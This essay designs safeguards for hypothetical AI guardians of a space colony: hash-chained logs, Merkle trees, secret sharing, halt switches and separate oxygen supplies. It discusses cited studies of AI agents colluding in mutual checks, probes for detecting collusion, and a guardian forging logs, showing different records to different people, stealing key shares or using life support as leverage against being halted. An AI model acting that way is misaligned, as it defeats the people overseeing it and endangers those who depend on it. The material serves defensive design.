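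In the colony, guardian A might discover it can skip a weekly health check and still mark it as done. If the false entry goes through, guardian B could learn the shortcut while inspecting A's work. Equal guardians are the most likely to pick up each other's shortcuts because they all do the same job. A shortcut in life support would be less useful to a guardian that only runs the school. Vaid tested only programming problems, and habits didn't always carry over from one problem to the next. In networks of 256 agents where cheating had spread, every agent followed the rules on the next problem.

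Watchers can also get into the habit of approving each other's work. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of AI agents check each other's analysis of computer code. Under the rules, an agent could accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the log was always too long to send. Accepting usually earned the larger reward, and many pairs began to accept work based on summaries instead. Cahyono then saved each pair's history and continued it under different conditions, using three AI models.

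| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reward stopped, and agents told | Both still accepted in 56, 100 and 97 percent of rounds, depending on the model |
| Reward stopped, one agent replaced | The newcomer always refused; the old agent accepted 56 to 99 percent of the time |
| Reward continued, one agent replaced | Joint acceptance returned within five rounds in 15 of 30, 15 of 15 and 13 of 15 runs |
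| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | Joint acceptance ended in every run |
| Complete logs allowed through | Agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of faulty work |

Fining the agents each time they accepted something without verifying it, and telling them why, worked well for only one of the three models. Deleting part of their memories usually failed too.

Of the two remedies that worked, wiping a guardian's memory would take away what it knows about the children, while letting the full logs through would require only some equipment and would remove the original reason for the habit. Designers should therefore never give guardians an inspection rule they can't follow, such as requiring B to read A's complete medical records over a link that carries only summaries. Cahyono studied one artificial task and selected pairs that had already started colluding, so the percentages may be too high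 for other settings. The cause may also be harder to find in a real colony.

### Looking for collusion inside the machines

If guardians did conspire, their conversations might look innocent. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) looked instead at activity inside the models. They trained probes on committee discussions where some agents had been told to collude, then combined the scores of all the agents in a group. In one test, a card-counting blackjack player passed hints to a partner through ordinary table talk. An AI monitor reading the talk couldn't distinguish these games from honest ones. According to one of the researchers, quoted by Oxford Engineering, another monitor that was told to look for suspicious behaviour flagged every game.

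The probes did far better: the best method for each of four models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random colluding game as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Results were weaker on collusion that arose without instructions, which is the kind a colony would have most reason to fear.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026) offer an explanation in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* They found that Rose and colleagues' type of probe had mostly learned to recognise the instruction to collude, so it couldn't distinguish real colluders from agents that received the instruction but refused (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained on agents' free choices scored 0.73 once the instruction was removed. Set to raise false alarms in 1 percent of honest discussions, it caught 45 percent of collusion attempts. If guardians colluded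 in one discussion out of 1,000, only about one alarm in 23 would be real.

The probes did much better in one test, scoring 0.995 when Mohsin and Rahman trained a tendency to collude into the models themselves, leaving no instruction for the probes to detect. The decision to collude does seem to leave traces that a probe can find. A colony would need separate hardware to read the guardians' internal activity, and nobody knows whether probes built before launch would still work on guardians that had been learning for 25 years.

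### Rivalry, false accusation and outright victory

Rewarding guardians for exposing each other may discourage collusion, but it can also create rivalry. Two guardians that gained from each other's failures might stop sharing medical knowledge. They might also compete for the children's loyalty by never refusing them anything.

Rewards also affect how often guardians report one another. If a confirmed report earns *R* points and a rejected one loses *P*, a guardian that only maximizes points will report when it judges the probability of wrongdoing to be above *P*/(*P* + *R*). If the penalty is nine times the reward, it will not report until it is 90 percent sure, which is far too late if it suspects that another guardian is harming a child. If the reward is nine times the penalty, it will report at 10 percent, and up to nine in ten such reports could be wrong. A low threshold makes sense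 if a report leads only to an inspection, but it would be dangerous if a report alone could shut a guardian down.

The worst outcome is that one guardian defeats the others. If each guardian independently has a 1 percent chance of turning hostile, the chance that at least one of three does is about 3 percent. If a hostile guardian takes over unless the others stop it, three guardians are safer than one only if the others succeed more than about two-thirds of the time. Stopping it could be difficult if the guardians have divided roles, since the one running life support could cut the power to the other two. Separate power supplies would protect against this as well as against fire, and no guardian should control all the repair robots.

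The colony also needs a way to undo a wrongful removal. If two guardians shut down a third, they should pause it and seal its memory rather than erase it, so that colonists could restart it later and get its account of the conflict. A guardian that destroyed its rivals would be the only one left, with nobody to contradict its account.

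## Records that cannot be altered unnoticed

A guardian that had defeated its rivals could also rewrite the logs. Cryptography can't stop whoever controls a computer from changing what it stores, but it can reveal the changes. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who kept an earlier fingerprint of it detect altered or deleted entries.

### A chain of daily entries

Suppose the guardian in the example colony writes one log entry a day. It then hashes that entry together with the previous day's hash:

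*h*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

H is the hash function. SHA-256, a common one, turns data of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint, usually written as 64 characters. The table uses invented four-character fingerprints. Years later, the guardian changes "sedative" to "vitamins" in the entry for day 2.

| Day | Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Air: oxygen at 21 percent | 7c1e | 7c1e |
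| 2 | Medical: sedative for 12 children | a35d | 0b94 |
| 3 | Birth: one girl | 19c8 | e2d7 |
| 4 | Command: lock the dormitory doors | f602 | 41fa |

The new entry for day 2 has a different hash. Each later hash depends on the one before it, so they all change too. A colonist who wrote down day 4's hash, f602, in a notebook that day would see that it is now 41fa. If the guardian left the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculated the hash for day 2 would get 0b94 instead of the stored a35d.

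One copied fingerprint can therefore reveal a change to any entry up to that day. It doesn't cover later entries or show which entry changed, though a colonist with a fingerprint for every day could find the first mismatch.

The colonist with the notebook is a witness, meaning a person or machine outside the guardian's control that keeps copies of the log's hashes. Without witnesses, the chain could not expose tampering by the guardian, which could alter an entry and recalculate 25 years of hashes almost instantly.

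### A tree for long logs

A guardian that made 110 entries a day would have about a million after 25 years. To connect an entry from the first year to today's fingerprint, a colonist would have to recalculate nearly the whole chain. A hash tree, often called a Merkle tree after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much quicker. The guardian hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint is left. With eight entries, and F(3–4) standing for the hash of F(3) and F(4) together, the tree looks like this:

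| Level | Fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Whole log | F(1–8) |
| Halves | F(1–4), F(5–8) |
| Pairs | F(1–2), F(3–4), F(5–6), F(7–8) |
| Entries | F(1), F(2), F(3), F(4), F(5), F(6), F(7), F(8) |

Suppose a colonist has F(1–8) in a notebook and wants to know whether entry 3 is in that log. The guardian supplies the entry and the hashes F(4), F(1–2) and F(5–8). The colonist hashes the entry to get F(3), combines it with F(4) to get F(3–4), combines that with F(1–2) to get F(1–4), and combines that with F(5–8). If the result matches the notebook, the entry is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof, so a log of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰) needs 20.

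A second kind of proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the colonist copied a fingerprint when the log had six entries. That fingerprint combined F(1–4) with F(5–6). The log now has eight entries, and the guardian supplies F(1–4), F(5–6) and F(7–8). The colonist combines the first two and checks the result against the old fingerprint, then combines all three in the tree's order and checks the result against the new one. Because F(1–4) and F(5–6) go into both calculations, the new log must begin with the same six entries.

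### From time stamps to website certificates

Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) describes a way to certify when a document was written without trusting the company that issues the time stamps. Each certificate includes information from the one before it, and customers keep their certificates. A sceptic can check a certificate by asking the next customer in line for theirs, then the next. The only fraud left is to fabricate a chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger, which would be much easier in a colony with 40 adults than in a large market.

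Publishing the hash makes such fraud even harder. The company Surety has done this since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows its current hash printed in the *New York Times*. To backdate a document, Surety would have to replace old newspapers in libraries and attics around the world.

In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey considered a computer that starts out honest and is later taken over by an attacker. The computer protects each log entry with a secret key, then replaces that key with a hash of it and erases the original. An attacker who breaks in on day 100 finds only the current key and can't work backwards to the keys needed to forge earlier entries. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key and can use it to check every entry. This would protect the colony's early records from a guardian whose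 judgement began to drift in its tenth year, but a guardian that was deceptive from the start could keep the old keys and use them to forge entries.

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), assume that nobody trusts the computer keeping the log. Auditors repeatedly ask it to prove that entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. For a log of 80 million entries, their hash tree can prove that an entry is present with about 3 kilobytes of data, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Their prototype handled more than 1,750 new entries a second, so it could easily handle the colony's 110 a day.

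A break-in at the Dutch company DigiNotar brought such trees into everyday use. DigiNotar was a certificate authority, an organisation that certifies to web browsers that websites are genuine. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google, which someone used to spy on about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. The spying went on for weeks before a user in Iran reported a browser warning. DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, so investigators couldn't rule out further false certificates. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and it went bankrupt within a month.

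Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which became a published specification in 2013. Authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, and major browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging. Nordberg (2014) points out in *Auditable logs?* that the logs use the kind of tree Crosby and Wallach describe. An authority can still issue a false certificate for Google, but Google can watch the logs for certificates it never asked for. The system works because the party affected by an entry can read it and knows whether it is right. Adult colonists could check their own medical records in the same way, but nobody could do this for an infant.

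### Different logs for different people

The checks described so far don't stop the guardian from keeping two logs. It could show half the colonists a log that lists the sedative and the other half one that lists vitamins. Both logs would pass every inclusion and consistency check for years. This is another Byzantine fault, like that of the guardian that told one colleague to seal a section and another to wait.

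Witnesses can discover that the guardian has shown them different versions of the record only by comparing their fingerprints for the same day. If it has shown one version to half of the 40 adults and another to the rest, a random pair will disagree about half the time. If it has deceived only one person, a random pair will include that person one time in 20. A monthly meeting where everyone reads out the latest fingerprint would catch either deception at once. The comparison must happen in person, because a guardian that carried their messages could change the fingerprints on the way.

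The guardian can't quietly merge the two logs later, since no new log can extend both. Once it has shown different logs to different colonists, it has to keep the two groups from ever comparing them, which would be hard in a sealed habitat of 200 people. Certificate Transparency's designers also expected browsers and other parties to exchange log fingerprints, but that never came into wide use.

A small colony should make every adult a witness. Haber and Stornetta's second scheme uses fewer witnesses, but it could be easy to defeat in a small colony. The hash of a document picks *k* people at random, and all of them must sign it. If a fraction *ε* of the population is corrupt, a forger has to try about *ε*⁻ᵏ versions of the document before the hash picks only corrupt people. That number can be enormous in a large population. In the example colony, suppose the guardian has corrupted 20 of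 the 40 adults and the hash picks ten witnesses. The guardian would need about 4,600 versions, which it could produce in under a second by varying some unimportant detail.

### Witnesses before anyone has grown up

Children can be witnesses long before they understand what they are doing. A nine-year-old can copy 64 characters into a notebook and check them against the log when grown up. Several children should copy each fingerprint so that they can compare copies and find mistakes. They need to copy all 64 characters, because if they copied only the first 16, the guardian could find a false log that matched in about 2⁶⁴ attempts. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second could do that in 18 seconds.

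Until the oldest children can write, the colony needs another way to detect altered records. Designers could include a sealed recorder with its own power supply that accepts one fingerprint a day and has no erase command. Its program would be even simpler than the one that counts the guardians' votes, so engineers could probably prove it correct. A robot could still smash the recorder, and the guardian could blame an accident. If there are several guardians, each could keep the others' fingerprints, but this fails if they collude.

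Earth can also be a witness, though a slow one. The guardian could send home a fingerprint of the log every day, and Earth could store it and send it back. A fingerprint from the day of the first birth, 25 years ago, would have returned about a year ago, so the example colony's adults could now check the log's first year against the returned fingerprints. They would need their own receiver, since the guardian could alter whatever passed through its radio, and some way to recognise a genuine message from Earth.

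### Calculating a hash without the guardian

A colonist who asks the guardian whether two hashes match has checked nothing. People can work out SHA-256 on paper, because it uses only additions, bit rotations and simple logic on 32-bit numbers. It processes data in 64-byte blocks, with 64 rounds of mixing per block. In 2014 the engineer Ken Shirriff did one round by hand in 16 minutes and 45 seconds. At that pace, a block takes about 18 hours. Combining two hashes takes two blocks, so checking an inclusion proof of 20 hashes would take about a month without sleep. Colonists couldn't do the steps in parallel, because each one needs the result of the previous one.

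The colonists could instead build a machine to compute the hashes. A processor as simple as those in 1970s home computers can run SHA-256. The parts might have to come from the guardian's workshop, but the colonists can test the finished machine by working out one block by hand and comparing the answer, or by changing one letter of a log entry and seeing whether the machine reports a mismatch. Two machines built by different people from different parts would be harder to rig than one.

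The recipe for the hash function would also have come from the guardian. Haber and Stornetta warn that a dishonest party might choose a function that makes it easy to find two documents with the same hash. SHA-256 offers some protection because its constants come from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers and the cube roots of the first 64. Colonists could recalculate them and would notice if the guardian had changed any. They would still have to trust the rest of the recipe, unless the designers had also engraved it somewhere on the ship.

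### An unaltered record can be false

If the guardian had written "vitamins" on day 2 in the first place, every hash would still match. A tamper-evident log can prove that nobody has changed an entry since a witness copied the fingerprint, but it can't prove that the entry was true or that the log is complete. If the rules require an air reading every day, a missing one will stand out, but an unexpected event that the guardian never records leaves no visible gap.

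Finding a false entry takes evidence from outside the log, such as a random comparison of a recorded air reading with the air itself. But the guardian has to record its account early. Haber and Stornetta point out that many records become incriminating only later, when it is too late to change them. A guardian that recorded the sedative as routine on day 2 could not remove that entry after a colonist fell ill 15 years later. The log therefore works much better against a cover-up that begins after the event than against a lie planned from the start.

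The Horizon scandal in Britain shows the harm of believing a record merely because a computer produced it. The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on its data. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't, and subpostmasters had little access to such evidence.

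In December 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. A tamper-evident log with copies of its fingerprints at each branch could have exposed the remote changes, but it would not have helped with many of the errors. In 2015, for example, a subpostmaster near Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen seemed stuck, so the subpostmaster kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The branch then appeared to be missing £24,000. Fujitsu sealed its archived data with checksums, a simple kind of fingerprint, and its staff cited these seals in court as a sign of the data's integrity, but even a perfect seal would have preserved all four entries.

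A colonist could end up in the subpostmasters' position if the guardian's log showed that the colonist had opened a valve and the colonist denied it. The colony's rules should therefore not treat an entry as more believable because it is unaltered. They should also let colonists add objections to the log, where the guardian could not later remove them without witnesses noticing.

### Would the mathematics hold?

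To replace an old entry unnoticed, the guardian needs a different entry with the same hash, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find if the 256-bit hash function has no flaws. A guardian that writes the entries itself can more easily prepare two versions with the same hash in advance, log one and swap in the other later. This takes only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, because any two of them might match. At a billion billion attempts a second, that is still about 11 trillion years. A faster computer wouldn't be enough, so the guardian would need to discover a flaw in the function, and it may be a far better mathematician than anyone in the colony.

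AI systems found such flaws in other parts of cryptography in 2026. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, had already inferred from US government advice that the problem was 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used for public-key signatures. In such a scheme, the signer has a secret key, everyone else has a matching public key, and a hard mathematical problem prevents people from working out the secret key from the public one. The government advice still allowed RSA, an older scheme. Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), takes this as a sign that AI systems had made no progress on factoring large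 numbers, the problem behind RSA.

Newer signature schemes use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic published an attack on some lattice problems in November, but it needs a quantum computer and is far from practical. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, this attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the weakest versions of the US standards. Older attacks need far less computation but are also far from practical. NIST (2026), the agency that sets those standards, remained confident in them.

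None of these results breaks a hash function like SHA-256. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, gives a reason based on Ian Cassels's remark that cryptography mixes "mathematics and muddle". Public-key schemes have a lot of mathematical structure that a new discovery could exploit, while hashes are mostly muddle. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, describes the hash function BLAKE3 as essentially a long series of additions, rotations and bit comparisons, chosen so that nobody can describe the whole more simply. Aumasson makes an exception for some hash functions built from cleaner algebra, so a colony should avoid those.

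Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The model's only result against AES, a cipher that mixes data much as hashes do, was an improved attack on a version with seven rounds of mixing instead of the full ten.

A more general threat came in October, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which had put a limit on how fast any algorithm could solve certain logic puzzles. The search for a matching hash can be written as such a puzzle. But Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store.

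This is good evidence that hashes are safer than signatures, but it doesn't show that they are safe from a guardian with decades to think. Predictions in this field can quickly become outdated. On November 28, Cook offered a reason to doubt that AI companies were hiding a break in public-key cryptography, and a week later the companies announced weaknesses. Hash functions have also failed. In 1991 Haber and Stornetta cited one by Ronald Rivest that seemed "reasonably secure", and within about five years a cryptographer had found two messages with the same hash. SHA-256 has lasted since 2001, but on a ship travelling at one percent of the speed of light, the colony's hash function would be 1,200 years old on arrival.

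The colony can at least avoid depending on the weaker kind of cryptography. Haber and Stornetta note that their chain needs no signatures to fix the order of entries. Where the colony needs signatures, such as for messages from Earth or votes among guardians, it can build them from hashes alone. In the simplest version, the signer makes two secret random numbers for each bit of a future message and publishes their hashes. To sign, the signer reveals one number from each pair, depending on whether the bit is 0 or 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published hashes, but forging a different message would require numbers that are still secret. Each set of numbers can safely sign only one message. Grown colonists could sign the same way, perhaps with a key split among several of them.

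If people suspect that a hash function is weakening, they can rehash the whole log with a new one before the old one breaks, as Haber and Stornetta suggest. This requires a warning, but news from Earth would take 12 years and arrive through the guardian's radio, and a guardian that found the flaw itself might keep quiet. It would be safer to hash every entry with two very different functions from the beginning and have witnesses copy both results. The guardian would then have to find a false entry that matched the original under both functions.

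### Records in paper and metal

Physical records don't depend on this mathematics. Haber and Stornetta describe laboratory notebooks whose pages are numbered and sewn in, so that it is difficult to remove or insert a page without leaving signs. Colonists could record births, deaths and injuries in such notebooks, in their own handwriting. Unlike a hash, a written page also lets people read what happened without a machine.

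The colony couldn't engrave its whole log in metal, but it could engrave hashes of the log, which people could use to check whether the digital copy had changed. One hash for each day of 25 years comes to about 584,000 characters, roughly the length of a long novel, while one for each year would fit on a single plate. If the hash function later failed, the engraved hashes would no longer be reliable evidence, so the plates should also include the most important entries in plain words.

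Write-once storage, such as a disc that a laser marks permanently, holds far more than a metal plate. But Crosby and Wallach note that commercial write-once devices are secure only if they work correctly. In the colony, the guardian might build the drive, control what the drive displays, and replace the disc with a new one.

A guardian with a workshop could also forge a metal plate, and wouldn't need a mathematical breakthrough. Colonists should keep several copies in places where the guardian's robots don't go, and scratch their names on each by hand. The guardian would then have to find every copy, including any it didn't know about, and imitate every scratch.

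## Powers kept for grown colonists

Colonists can use a log to prove that the guardian gave twelve children a sedative, but they need reserved powers to stop the next dose. These are decisions that the guardian can't carry out, or can't block, without grown colonists. Designers would have to write these powers for people born centuries later and make the powers hard for the guardian to ignore.

### Vetoes, consents and commands

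A reserved power can be a veto, a consent requirement or a command. Under a veto, the guardian announces a plan and goes ahead unless the colonists object before a deadline. Under a consent requirement, it has to wait until they agree. With a command, the colonists decide and the guardian can't block their decision.

When nobody answers, a decision subject to veto goes ahead, but one that requires consent is blocked. This is the main difference between the two powers, and it would apply to every such decision in the first 21 years, when there are no adults to answer. The table lists a suggested power for each of five decisions.

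| Decision | Power for grown colonists | Before anyone has grown up |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the guardian's goals | Required consent | The goals stay as they were at launch |
| Changing the number of births | Required consent | Eight births a year continue |
| Opening sealed archives | Command | The archives stay shut |
| Halting the guardian | Command | Only another guardian or a simple safety device can do it |
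| Control of air | Command over a separate supply, and a veto over changes to the main one | The guardian runs everything |

Freezing the goals for 21 years prevents the guardian from correcting mistakes in them. If the designers had made "keep oxygen at 21 percent" a goal, the guardian would not be allowed to change it, even if it discovered that the level was wrong. The designers should therefore define goals broadly, such as keeping the children healthy, and leave settings such as the oxygen level open to change.

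Births need an exception, because the guardian should be able to pause births without asking if it finds that infants are falling ill. But it could also use indefinite pauses to keep the number of adults low, so any pause should end after a fixed time unless grown colonists extend it.

Even a clearly worded consent leaves open what the people giving it are supposed to judge. Lawyers have argued about this in relation to trusts, in which trustees manage property for others, called beneficiaries. Some trusts also have a protector, who must approve certain decisions. In *A and 6 others v C and 13 others*, the judges Briggs and Richards (2026) describe a dispute over family trusts worth billions of pounds. The trustees proposed to divide the property between two branches of the family, starting from a split of two-thirds to one-third. The protectors thought this unfair and were inclined to refuse.

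Two courts in Bermuda held that the protectors could not refuse a lawful plan on the ground that they thought it was a bad one. Their "narrow role" was only to check that reasonable trustees could have chosen the plan. Both courts worried that a wider role would lead to deadlock. In March 2026 the Privy Council, Bermuda's highest court of appeal, took the opposite view. According to Mondaq's *Protector powers re-examined*, protectors have the wide role unless the trust document says otherwise, so they can refuse a plan on that ground.

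The colony's rules should state the wide role explicitly. Suppose the guardian proposes 20 births next year instead of eight. In the narrow role, the colonists could refuse only a proposal that no reasonable guardian would make, and they learned what is reasonable from the guardian. In the wide role, they could refuse because they don't want to look after so many infants. A deadlock would do little harm, since births would continue at eight a year.

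The number of people who must agree to a refusal also matters. In the Bermuda trusts, the protectors could refuse only if they were unanimous. Among the colony's 40 adults, that rule would let one loyal supporter of the guardian stop the other 39 from refusing.

### A secret in pieces

If the rule that the guardian must ask first is part of its own program, the rule is only as reliable as the guardian, so something outside the guardian has to enforce it. A hand-operated switch could halt the guardian by disconnecting it from its machines. A simple circuit could prevent unauthorized changes to its goals by blocking any new instructions that arrive without a secret number known only to the colonists. A secret number could also unlock an encrypted archive.

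No single colonist should know the full number. Ordinary locks are a clumsy way to arrange this. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir instead gives each person one number, called a share. Any *k* of the *n* shares are enough to work out the secret, but *k* − 1 shares give no information about it.

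Suppose the secret is 11 and any three colonists should be able to recover it. The designers choose two random numbers, here 5 and 3, and write

*f*(*x*) = 11 + 5*x* + 3*x*²

The designers calculate modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The first colonist's share is 2, from *f*(1) = 19. The second's is 16, from *f*(2) = 33, and the third's is 2, from *f*(3) = 53. The designers then destroy the formula.

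Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, just as two points fix a straight line. The secret is the curve's value at *x* = 0, and for these three colonists that value is always

3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3)

With their shares, this is 6 − 48 + 2, or −40. Adding 17 three times gives 11, which is in the range from 0 to 16.

If the guardian steals the first two shares, it can calculate from the formula that the secret is the third share plus 9, modulo 17. If the third share is 2, the secret is 11, and if it is 3, the secret is 12. The third share could equally well be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too. More computing power wouldn't help, as it might against a hash, because the stolen shares contain no information about the secret.

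A real secret would have to be far longer, or the guardian could try all 17 possibilities on the lock. An encrypted archive would also be only as safe as its cipher, however well the colonists had shared the key. Shamir's method can avoid the cipher by splitting the archive itself, block by block, but then every colonist has to keep a share as large as the whole archive.

The colonists also need a safe way to combine their shares. In Shamir's example, a company's cheque-signing machine rebuilds the secret key from three executives' cards, uses it and destroys it. A machine from the guardian's workshop might keep a copy of the key, so for an important secret, colonists could do the arithmetic on paper. The multiplications would be long, but they could divide them up, which they couldn't do with the steps of a hash.

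Requiring every share would be a mistake. For its 2025 online election, an association of cryptographers gave three trustees one share each of the decryption key and needed all three shares to count the votes. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that one trustee permanently lost a share, so nobody could learn the result. The association decided to hold the election again, requiring only two of the three shares.

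The example colony might require shares from 21 of its 40 adults to use the power. It could then lose 19 shares and still use the power, though any 20 adults could block it by withholding theirs. If eight people reach adulthood each year, the first adults would wait two years before there were 21 of them.

A threshold of 21 would also become too low, because 21 people will be only about a fifth of the adults when the colony has 100. Shamir's method allows new shares for people who grow up, without changing anyone else's, as long as *k* stays the same. But to raise the threshold, the colonists would need a new curve with more terms. They would also need a new secret, because 21 people with old shares could still recover the old one.

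### Who keeps the shares until then

Secret sharing protects against someone who has too few shares, but a guardian that looks after the colony's stores for 21 years could collect all of them. If the designers sealed 40 shares in separate packets before launch, the guardian could open every packet before the first child learned to read.

The harm from a guardian copying a secret depends on the power the secret controls. With the secret for changing its goals, the guardian could forge the colonists' consent. With the archive's secret, it could read the archive and prepare answers to it. Copying the secret that halts the guardian would do little harm, since the guardian could presumably stop itself anyway. The danger with the halt secret is that the guardian would destroy the shares or replace them with false ones. If the third colonist's share changed from 2 to 3, the same arithmetic would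 give 12, and the lock wouldn't open. Extra copies of the shares protect against destruction but make theft easier, so they suit the halt secret but not the other two.

If the colony has three guardians, they could divide the packets 13, 13 and 14. With a threshold of 15 or more, no guardian could recover the secret alone. With a threshold of 26 or less, no guardian could make it unrecoverable by destroying its packets, because at least 26 would remain. The colony's threshold of 21 satisfies both conditions. It doesn't protect against two guardians conspiring, since together they would hold at least 26 packets. A threshold of 28 would stop them from recovering the secret, but any one guardian could then make it unrecoverable by destroying its packets.

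With only one guardian, the designers could lock the packets in a vault that opens by clockwork. The guardian's robots could cut it open, but they would have to repair it well enough to deceive the people who later inspected it. Keeping the shares on Earth would put them out of the robots' reach, but Earth would have to send them through the guardian's radio. A colonist could send Earth a personal encryption key at 21 and get back a share encrypted with it at 45, but the guardian could substitute its own key and read the share.

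The first adults could change the secrets if the circuit that guards the goals accepted a new secret from anyone who supplied the old one. The change would make any copy of the old secret useless. If the guardian had already made such a change, the colonists would know that something was wrong because their shares would not work. The circuit should also have a mechanical counter that records each use. If the counter did not read zero on the day the first colonists grew up, somebody would have given consent on their behalf.

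None of this can make the guardian forget an archive it has read. The designers should fill the archive with material that stays useful even after the guardian has read it, such as manuals for the air plant and plans of the guardian's wiring.

### Who decides that a colonist has grown up

A colonist can use these powers only after a person or machine has recognised them as grown. If the guardian makes that decision, it can withhold the powers indefinitely by never recognising anyone as grown.

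The United States faced a similar problem when it planned governments for its western lands. Congress's *Ordinance of 1787*, usually called the Northwest Ordinance, first gave each district a governor and judges whom the settlers did not elect. Once a district had 5,000 free adult men, they could elect representatives, but only "upon giving proof thereof to the governor", who would then lose some of his power. Even then, no law could take effect without the governor's assent, and he could dissolve the assembly. At 60,000 free inhabitants, the district could become a state.

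A guardian would have more influence over a headcount than any governor, because it controls births. A fixed date is harder to manipulate but does not depend on how the colony is doing. Of the three, only an examination measures ability, but the guardian would teach the course, set the questions and mark the answers. Officials in the American South used literacy tests for decades to stop Black citizens from voting.

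| Trigger | How the guardian could delay it | How it could go wrong with an honest guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Falsify the calendar | Births start late, and the powers pass to children or to nobody |
| Headcount | Slow down births or misstate ages | An epidemic keeps the number too low for years |
| Examination | Teach badly or mark harshly | The designers test the wrong skills |

Combining these conditions would work better than using any one alone. Suppose the powers pass when 20 colonists have reached the age of 21, or 25 years after the first birth if that comes sooner. The example colony met the first condition two years ago. If the guardian had allowed only two births a year, meeting that condition would have taken 30 years, but the 25-year limit would have transferred the powers this year to the colony's ten adults. The threshold for using a power would then have to be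 a share of the adults, since ten people could not meet a threshold of 21 votes.

The date should come from a sealed clock, and witnesses should record each birth in their notebooks. Colonists of different ages would also know who was born before whom.

Examinations are still useful for dangerous jobs. Nobody should take over the oxygen plant without knowing how to restart a pump. The test should be practical and held in front of other colonists, using a spare pump, so that everyone can see whether the pump starts. Anyone who fails should be kept away from the pump but should still be allowed to vote.

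### A key and an oxygen supply

Colonists with a working halt switch might still be afraid to use it if the guardian ran the only oxygen plant. The guardian could deter them without a threat by telling them, perhaps truthfully, that the plant might not run safely if the guardian were halted.

Charles Cockell, an astrobiologist at the University of Edinburgh, has studied how this kind of dependence could lead to tyranny in space. *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008) argues that lethal surroundings require much more regulation than life on Earth, and that people's dependence on each other gives someone the means to control them. The usual protections against tyranny would be weak or missing, and the laws needed to replace them might themselves become despotic. *Essay on the Causes and Consequences of Extraterrestrial Tyranny* (2010) argues that isolation makes this worse. Cockell has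 human rulers in mind, but a guardian would have the same means of control.

Cockell's remedy is "freedom engineering", which means designing equipment to be hard to use for coercion. In the Space Settlement Progress interview *Freedom Engineering in Space*, Cockell recommends producing oxygen in several places and by different methods, including greenhouses. This overlaps with ordinary redundancy, but three oxygen plants under one guardian would be redundant without giving the colonists any more freedom than one plant would. Safety measures can also reduce freedom. For example, cameras that check a habitat for structural damage may make the colonists safer but less free.

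Ground Based Space Matters' *Freedom Engineering*, a summary of one of Cockell's talks, suggests giving each habitat its own version of MOXIE, a NASA device that makes oxygen from carbon dioxide. But MOXIE needs a zirconium catalyst, so whoever controlled the catalyst could control the oxygen. The colonists would therefore need their own stock of spare parts and a power source the guardian couldn't shut off.

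The colonists could start by storing oxygen. A person uses about 0.84 kilograms a day, so 30 days' supply for 200 people would weigh about five tonnes, compared with Hein and Baxter's 260 tonnes for a second guardian. They would also need to store chemicals to absorb carbon dioxide, which would otherwise poison them long before the oxygen ran out. With both, they could halt the guardian for a month while they looked for a fault. The guardian could still outlast these supplies by waiting, so in the long run the colonists would need their own air-processing plant and the skill to run it.

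Cockell concedes that a determined despot with enough support could still take over, and says the aim is to make tyranny depend on many safeguards failing. That aim seems right for a machine guardian too. Separate oxygen plants would not stop a guardian that controlled every robot, but it would have to send robots to seize the plants, and everyone would see that happen.

The planetary scientist Ian Crawford argues in *Brightening the Skies* (2022) that federal government on Earth and between planets could reduce the risk of tyranny in space. A federation could help settlements within reach of each other, but not a colony as isolated as the one in the example.

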